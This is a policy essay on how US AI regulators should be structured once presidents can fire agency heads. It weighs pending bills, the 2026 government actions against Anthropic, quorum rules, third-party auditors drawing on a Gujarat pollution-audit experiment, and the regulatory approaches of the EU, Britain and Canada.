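|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616, 2024) | Under secretary of commerce for AI safety | President, with Senate consent | President |
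| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Secretary of energy | President, with Senate consent | President |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Director of CAISI, in Commerce | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 2026 text) | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, late 2026) | Secretary of commerce, working through CAISI | President, with Senate consent | President |

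The earliest of these came from Mitt Romney, a Republican, with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would let an under secretary prohibit the release of a model whose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks were not sufficiently mitigated. The section creating the post sets no fixed term and gives no protection from removal. A developer could appeal to the secretary of commerce, who could change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate." So even if Congress had protected the under secretary from removal, a political appointee could still have overruled the decision. The bill would also exempt up to 50 of the office's staff from the ordinary civil service rules on hiring and firing.

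In 2023, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for an "independent oversight body", but their 2025 bill would give oversight to the secretary of energy. The secretary would run a testing program that developers must join before releasing advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill creates no separate officer with authority over the program.

The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan, relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The two sponsors' later bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), relies instead on a new under secretary, who would write rules and license the private auditors who check developers. The under secretary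 would also receive incident reports, while the secretary would issue emergency orders, according to the section-by-section summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

Having the secretary appoint the official puts one person between the president and the official, but this is weak protection. A president can order the secretary to fire the official and fire the secretary for refusing. Richard Nixon did much the same in 1973, when he ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order. The dismissal did Nixon severe political damage, but firing a little-known under secretary over one AI model would probably do a president much less. If the secretary alone makes the appointment, the Senate also loses its chance to question the nominee in public.

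Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how either regulator's head would be appointed or removed, but both would sit under a commerce secretary whom the president can fire. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could personally block a release, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

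These bills are weak evidence that their sponsors accept the case for presidential control. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors argued for outside checks on companies but did not discuss who should control the regulator. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, wanted "an outside set of eyes" on the developers' work. Commerce already has people who test models, which is reason enough to put a new program there. The Supreme Court's ruling does not fully explain why sponsors chose departments, since Romney, Hawley and Blumenthal did so before it.

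### Secrecy and speed

The text of Romney's bill strongly supports the security premise. The under secretary would need national security experience and would work with eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency. An official who reports to the president can settle a dispute among such agencies more easily than an outside commission can.

Independent agencies can handle secrets and act on security advice, but they can be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked with classified information for decades. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other executive agencies asked the FCC to revoke China Telecom's authorization to provide service in the United States, and the FCC did so in October 2021. An 18-month delay would be far too long if a frontier model had a dangerous flaw.

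Speed matters most in emergencies, and several bills treat emergencies separately. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

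Routine reviews allow much more time. Romney's bill gives the under secretary 90 days to review a model and the secretary another 90 to decide an appeal. A five-member commission could meet those deadlines. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let the president's appointees stop a dangerous model immediately, but not to let them decide every license.

### The June 2026 export-control order

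On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the department's action as a temporary block on access to new models.

The legal case for export controls rests on national security and foreign policy, because Congress authorized them for those purposes. Bullock's account of the reaction to Mythos shows that the government was already worried about hacking. The Commerce Department could act quickly, without a new statute, a hearing or a vote, as supporters of presidential control want.

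The order is a poor example of accountability, though. Another executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to top models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalizing the administration's current approach. The Information (November 2026) reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This secrecy makes it hard for voters to judge the president on how the licensing system works.

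Secrecy also makes the charge of favoritism hard to settle. Anthropic received a compulsory order, whereas OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The difference could reflect a president's wish to hurt Anthropic, but it could also reflect what the models could do or how readily each company cooperated. OpenAI faced restrictions too, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the government singled out Anthropic.

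A court would have had trouble finding out, because the export control statute exempts most decisions from the law under which judges ordinarily review agency action. A developer would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Under an ordinary licensing statute, a court could ask whether the regulator had explained its decision and had evidence for it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

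The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work.

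The government's main security argument was that Anthropic could influence its models after the military had come to depend on them. Anthropic regarded the designation as punishment for its public position. Critics also pointed to OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon agreement on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement included principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility for the use of force. If the terms were equivalent, the designation looks like hostility to one company. But OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful uses, so the Pentagon could reasonably see a difference in who would decide the hard cases.

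Each side has won once in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Commentary written before late September therefore tends to overstate the strength of Anthropic's legal position.

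The majority's reasoning gives the Pentagon broad discretion. Almost any company that runs or updates its own models can influence them, so the same argument could cover most of Anthropic's competitors. A risk that nearly every supplier poses cannot by itself explain why the government singled out Anthropic, though this does not prove that the Pentagon acted in bad faith.

The case also weakens the claim that one chain of command produces a consistent policy. Four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed the September safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies. The government could defend both acts, since a company may be unsuitable for military work and still make useful safety promises, but it had no single view of whether Anthropic was a partner or a threat.

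CAISI's history raises similar doubts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it from the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute in 2025, without a statute. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may have improved coordination, but it bypassed the formal chain of command. Presidential control can make agencies agree at a given moment, but it protects much less against a change of mind or president.

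### Whether an independent commission would have helped

An independent AI commission would probably not have prevented either action against Anthropic, because Commerce held the power over exports and the Pentagon held the power over defense suppliers. Even under the old law, a separate agency whose commissioners were protected from removal could not have vetoed either department's decision.

A commission could have changed the export case if Congress had also limited the Commerce Department's powers. For example, a law might have barred Commerce from using export controls to block domestic access to a model the commission had licensed, except in a short emergency. Before *Slaughter*, the president would have needed the agreement of commissioners he could not fire at will to keep the model off the domestic market after the emergency. Now he could fire them, though he would still have to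 do so in public.

Congress would find it much harder to give a commission any say over the Pentagon's suppliers. Choosing equipment for the armed forces is close to the center of the president's job, and even strong defenders of independent agencies rarely want a civilian regulator to make military purchases. The commission could at most have published technical findings on how far a developer can alter a model already in military use. Anthropic and the government could both have cited those findings in court.

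## What could replace removal protection

Congress can no longer stop a president from firing AI commissioners at will, but it can make the firings less useful to him. It can set voting rules that a commission with too few members cannot meet, leave officials less discretion to abuse, and assign model testing to people the president does not employ.

### Party balance, quorums and supermajority votes

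Suppose the president fires two members of the hypothetical five-member AI commission because they oppose a license for a company he favors. The remaining three are all from his party, which can hold at most three seats by law. Whether they can grant the license depends on how many members must take part (the quorum) and how many votes a decision needs.

If the quorum is three and a majority of those present decides, the firings help the president. The three remaining members can still meet, and they need only two votes to grant the license, while the full commission needed three.

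If a five-member commission has a quorum of four and the president fires both minority members, the remaining three cannot act. The president would do better to fire only one, because his party could then outvote the other three to one. The remaining minority member could still block a vote by staying away, and firing that member too would leave the commission without a quorum.

A rule requiring four votes for every license is stricter. The president's party has only three, so it always needs a vote from the minority, and firing minority members leaves fewer people who could cast it.

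| Voting rule | President fires one minority member | President fires both |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three, majority of those present | His party wins 3-1 | Two votes can decide |
| Quorum of four, majority of those present | His party wins 3-1 if all four attend | Commission cannot act |
| Four votes needed | All four must agree | Commission cannot act |

These results hold only if the law sets fixed numbers. The FTC's quorum is a majority of the commissioners in office, so the agency could keep working after Trump's firings left it with two members.

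Presidents generally cannot appoint acting members to independent commissions, so a replacement needs Senate confirmation. But on a five-member commission, a limit of three members per party does not reserve the other two seats for the opposition, because the president could nominate independents or members of the other party who agree with him.

The four-vote rule also has a serious flaw, because a president with two loyal commissioners could use it to block a license for a company he disliked. If the law instead required four votes to refuse a license, two commissioners could force the approval of a dangerous model. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four of six votes for most actions, has often deadlocked along party lines over whether to enforce the law.

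Former FTC official Andrew Gavil warned at the August 2026 conference where Slaughter spoke that politicians could exploit a quorum rule, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A president could refuse to nominate members, or the Senate could refuse to confirm them, leaving the agency with too few members to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, had a similar problem after Trump fired one of its members in January 2025. It lacked a quorum for most of that year. A president who wants less regulation may welcome that result.

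Slaughter suggested that no merger should get clearance while the FTC lacks a quorum, which would push the president and the Senate to fill the seats. An equivalent rule for AI would bar licenses for new models until the commission had a quorum again. Developers would then lobby hard for new commissioners, but they would also have their releases delayed by a dispute they did not cause. The rule would put no pressure on a president who wanted to halt AI releases, since he could do so by emptying the commission. Congress would also need an emergency rule so that someone could still suspend a dangerous model when there was no quorum.

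Quorum rules are likely to survive in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the options left after *Slaughter*. It warns that these requirements could make an agency slow or unable to act. A four-vote rule is more vulnerable to challenge because it gives the opposing party a veto over how the president's subordinates carry out the law. Roberts wrote of the president that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work." Defenders of the rule would reply that the president can still fire every member. Party limits could also be challenged because they restrict whom the president may appoint. In *Myers*, the Court accepted that Congress may set reasonable qualifications for officers, but it has not settled whether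 party membership is one.

MacCarthy still prefers a bipartisan commission because a single administrator would add no protection, while a majority vote leaves some room for independent decisions. The example supports this when the quorum is high enough. A president can privately pressure a single administrator to change a decision, but to break a commission's quorum he has to fire commissioners publicly and then explain why the agency has stopped working.

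### Narrower powers

In his concurrence in the Supreme Court's decision, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed reducing agencies' powers instead. Like Sotomayor, he thought Congress might not have let independent agencies write so many rules and judge so many cases if it had expected presidents to control them. He imagined a company out of favor with the White House that might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile new rule from another and an in-house case at a third.

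Justice Gorsuch doubted that Congress could fix this. Congress can give an agency a power by simple majority, but a president will probably veto a bill that takes it back, so repeal may need two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch called this a ratchet. He wanted the courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking Congress can hand over, but no other justice joined his opinion.

The ratchet is a good reason to give a new agency only narrow powers at first. Congress could also let the licensing power expire after five years, so that a president who had abused it would need Congress's consent to keep it. But a deadlocked Congress might let useful safety rules lapse too.

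At the conference, Maureen Ohlhausen, the former acting FTC chair, made the more practical suggestion that Congress write clearer, more specific laws for the FTC. She pointed to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as a success. An AI statute in this style might list the tests a model must pass and require the regulator to license any model that passes them. An official would have little room to present a favor or a punishment as a technical judgment, and a court could compare the licensing decision with the test results.

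Even the children's privacy law, though, lets the FTC decide when and how websites must seek parental consent, a power Roberts used as an example of executive discretion. AI tests also go out of date much faster than privacy rules, so Congress would have to let someone revise them. And a detailed law does not force a president to enforce it, because the Court lets the executive decide how aggressively to pursue violators.

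Congress could make the regulator go to court for penalties instead of imposing them itself. For some violations, it may have to. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. The American Antitrust Institute reports that in 2026 a federal appeals court relied on Jarkesy to bar the FTC from pursuing deceptive advertising cases in its own hearings. Going to court is slower, but a president could not get a developer fined merely by replacing the commissioners.

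Judges could also guard against settlements that are too lenient. Under the Tunney Act, the Justice Department must submit its antitrust settlements to a court, which decides whether they serve the public interest. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, supported extending the act to the FTC, at least while the commission isn't bipartisan. Gavil suggested applying it only when no commissioner had dissented, which would give the chair a small incentive to keep minority members. Bilal Sayyed, another former FTC official, warned that the act itself may be unconstitutional. Gavil thought the dispute was narrower, over whether a judge who rejects a settlement can order the government to keep litigating. The act also doesn't cover cases that an agency never brings.

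### Moving the tests outside government

Andrew Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that Congress should insulate fact-finding from politics rather than keep trying to insulate political decisions. He would separate measuring what a model can do from deciding what to do about it. CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, would set measurement standards. Private testers called independent verification organizations would compete to assess models against risk limits set by Congress or by regulation. Elected and accountable officials would still decide on fines and bans.

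Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, and he is too confident about it. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, and protecting its director from removal would raise unresolved legal questions about inferior officers. Whoever accredits the testers can also threaten to drop one that reports unwelcome results. Even if the results are accurate, a president who dislikes them isn't bound by them. Congress could partly fix this by requiring the regulator to explain in writing any decision that contradicts the test results, and by letting developers and affected members of the public challenge the explanation in court.

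The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, makes a more careful case for private auditors. Supporters usually argue that auditors can pay more for scarce technical staff and adapt faster than an agency. He adds that they could partly shield oversight from politics, because officials would intervene only when they granted or reviewed a license. A president could not fire an auditor's leaders. Auditors could also help the public judge claims such as those behind the June 2026 export-control order, where the government kept its evidence secret and Anthropic had an interest in its own account.

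Wilf-Townsend does not think complete independence from government is possible or desirable, and he would leave national security reviews with the executive branch. He also warns that a badly designed auditing system could be worse than a well-designed public agency. For example, regulators' reliance on private credit rating agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

### The Gujarat experiment

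Some of the best evidence on private auditors comes from India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly pollution audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years, working with the state regulator. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system with four parts:

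- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than an honest audit usually cost.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from hiring better auditors.

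Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Plants with readings more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants slightly over it. The estimated reduction in pollution is sensitive to a few control plants with extreme readings, and excluding the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The experiment also tested all four changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown. The regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

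The experiment is strong evidence that auditors need independence from the companies they audit. It provides much less evidence about independence from the government, and the two kinds of independence can conflict. A central fund and assigned auditors would stop an AI developer from choosing an auditor for a favorable report, but the office that ran the fund would control the auditors' income. If that office answered to the president, he could use it to pressure the auditors. A random draw under a published formula would reduce this danger, provided the office could not easily remove auditors from the pool.

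Repeat measurements would also be harder to use for AI, because pollution has standard units, while two competent teams can disagree about how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish bad results, and without such a regulator, better audits might change little.

### State audit laws and the limits on private power

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act, including its own published safety plan. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.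 But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. The act has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements.

The state may also struggle to spot a weak audit, because no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These sums are small for a frontier developer. The law's one advantage over any federal design is that the president cannot fire a state attorney general, though Congress could still override the law.

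Connecticut chose a voluntary pilot program that will run from July 2027 to June 2030. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state may approve up to five verification organizations, each proposing its own definition of acceptable risk. A developer can use a favorable assessment as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage, but not when the state brings a case. The state's consumer protection commissioner can revoke an organization's approval if its participation "would not be in the public interest." This vague standard gives the commissioner the kind of leverage that private testing is meant to remove. It would be safer to require a formal process first, as Wilf-Townsend suggests for cases where the government wants to end an auditor's contract.

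Legislatures remain divided over independent verification, although Freedman thinks the debate is nearly settled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement before their frontier AI bills became law.

A federal law would also have to respect limits on giving government power to private bodies. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a system in which producers proposed prices and a government agency had the final say. In 2025 it used similar reasoning to allow a private company to help run a telecoms subsidy fund under the FCC's control. Courts therefore seem likely to allow a private AI tester that reports to a regulator, but not one that could ban a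 model by itself. Closer supervision by officials would help satisfy the courts, but the tester would then provide less insulation from politics.

Congress also cannot avoid the removal rule by calling a regulator private. It set up the board that oversees company auditors as a nonprofit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board's members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from removal.

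Public bodies outside the executive branch could do some of the testing. Gavil proposed rebuilding the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, as investigators for Congress. They could not enforce the law, but they could examine how a regulator had treated a company and publish their findings. The president could not fire them, but he might refuse them documents, and members of Congress could pressure them.

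### The EU, Britain and Canada

Other governments have generally not given AI regulators the kind of independence the FTC once had. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias," but lets each country decide how to organize them. Spain's AI agency, for example, is attached to a ministry. The act is stricter about certain sensitive uses of AI by police, border agencies and courts, which countries must place under the oversight of data protection authorities or bodies with equivalent independence. This makes sense because the government is the user in these cases, and a minister should not supervise the ministry's own systems.

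The main EU regulator of the most capable general-purpose models is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, so a French or German leader cannot legally direct the office's decisions about a local company. But the office has no independence from the Commission, which also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. According to CSIS, the AI Act also does not require outside evaluations of these models.

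Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and publishes research but has no legal power to license models or fine their developers. A minister could interfere with its work or cut its budget but could not use it to block a company's product. This resembles Freedman's split between measurement and decisions, except that the government controls both.

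Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act offered a weaker form of independence. It would have let the industry minister name a senior official in the minister's own department as AI commissioner and delegate powers to that person. Critics objected that the department was also responsible for promoting the industry. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

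These examples show that democracies can regulate or test AI without removal protection, but they are weaker evidence that presidential control is safe in the United States. A British or Canadian minister needs parliament's continuing support, while Congress can remove a president only by impeachment and conviction.

### Why the FTC's status matters to Europe

The EU protects the independence of privacy regulators from government much more strongly. Its data protection law requires "complete independence" for national privacy authorities and lets governments dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

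The same concern affects American companies that receive personal data from Europe. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the European Commission must consider, among other things, whether a country has an effective independent supervisory authority. Under a 2023 arrangement, American companies can receive the data if they promise to follow certain privacy principles. The FTC enforces most of these promises by treating violations as deceptive practices. MacCarthy therefore argues that *Slaughter* has put the arrangement at risk.

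The ruling puts the arrangement at risk but does not end it automatically. EU law requires protection essentially equivalent to Europe's, but not identical institutions. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. A lower EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, but it judged the law as it stood in 2023, when FTC commissioners still had removal protection. If the arrangement fell, companies would have to rely on more cumbersome legal tools, such as standard contracts.

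A quorum or supermajority rule at the FTC would only partly answer European objections. Such rules can stop a president from using the agency after he has fired its members, but the EU's test also includes whether the authority can work effectively, and an agency without a quorum cannot enforce privacy promises.
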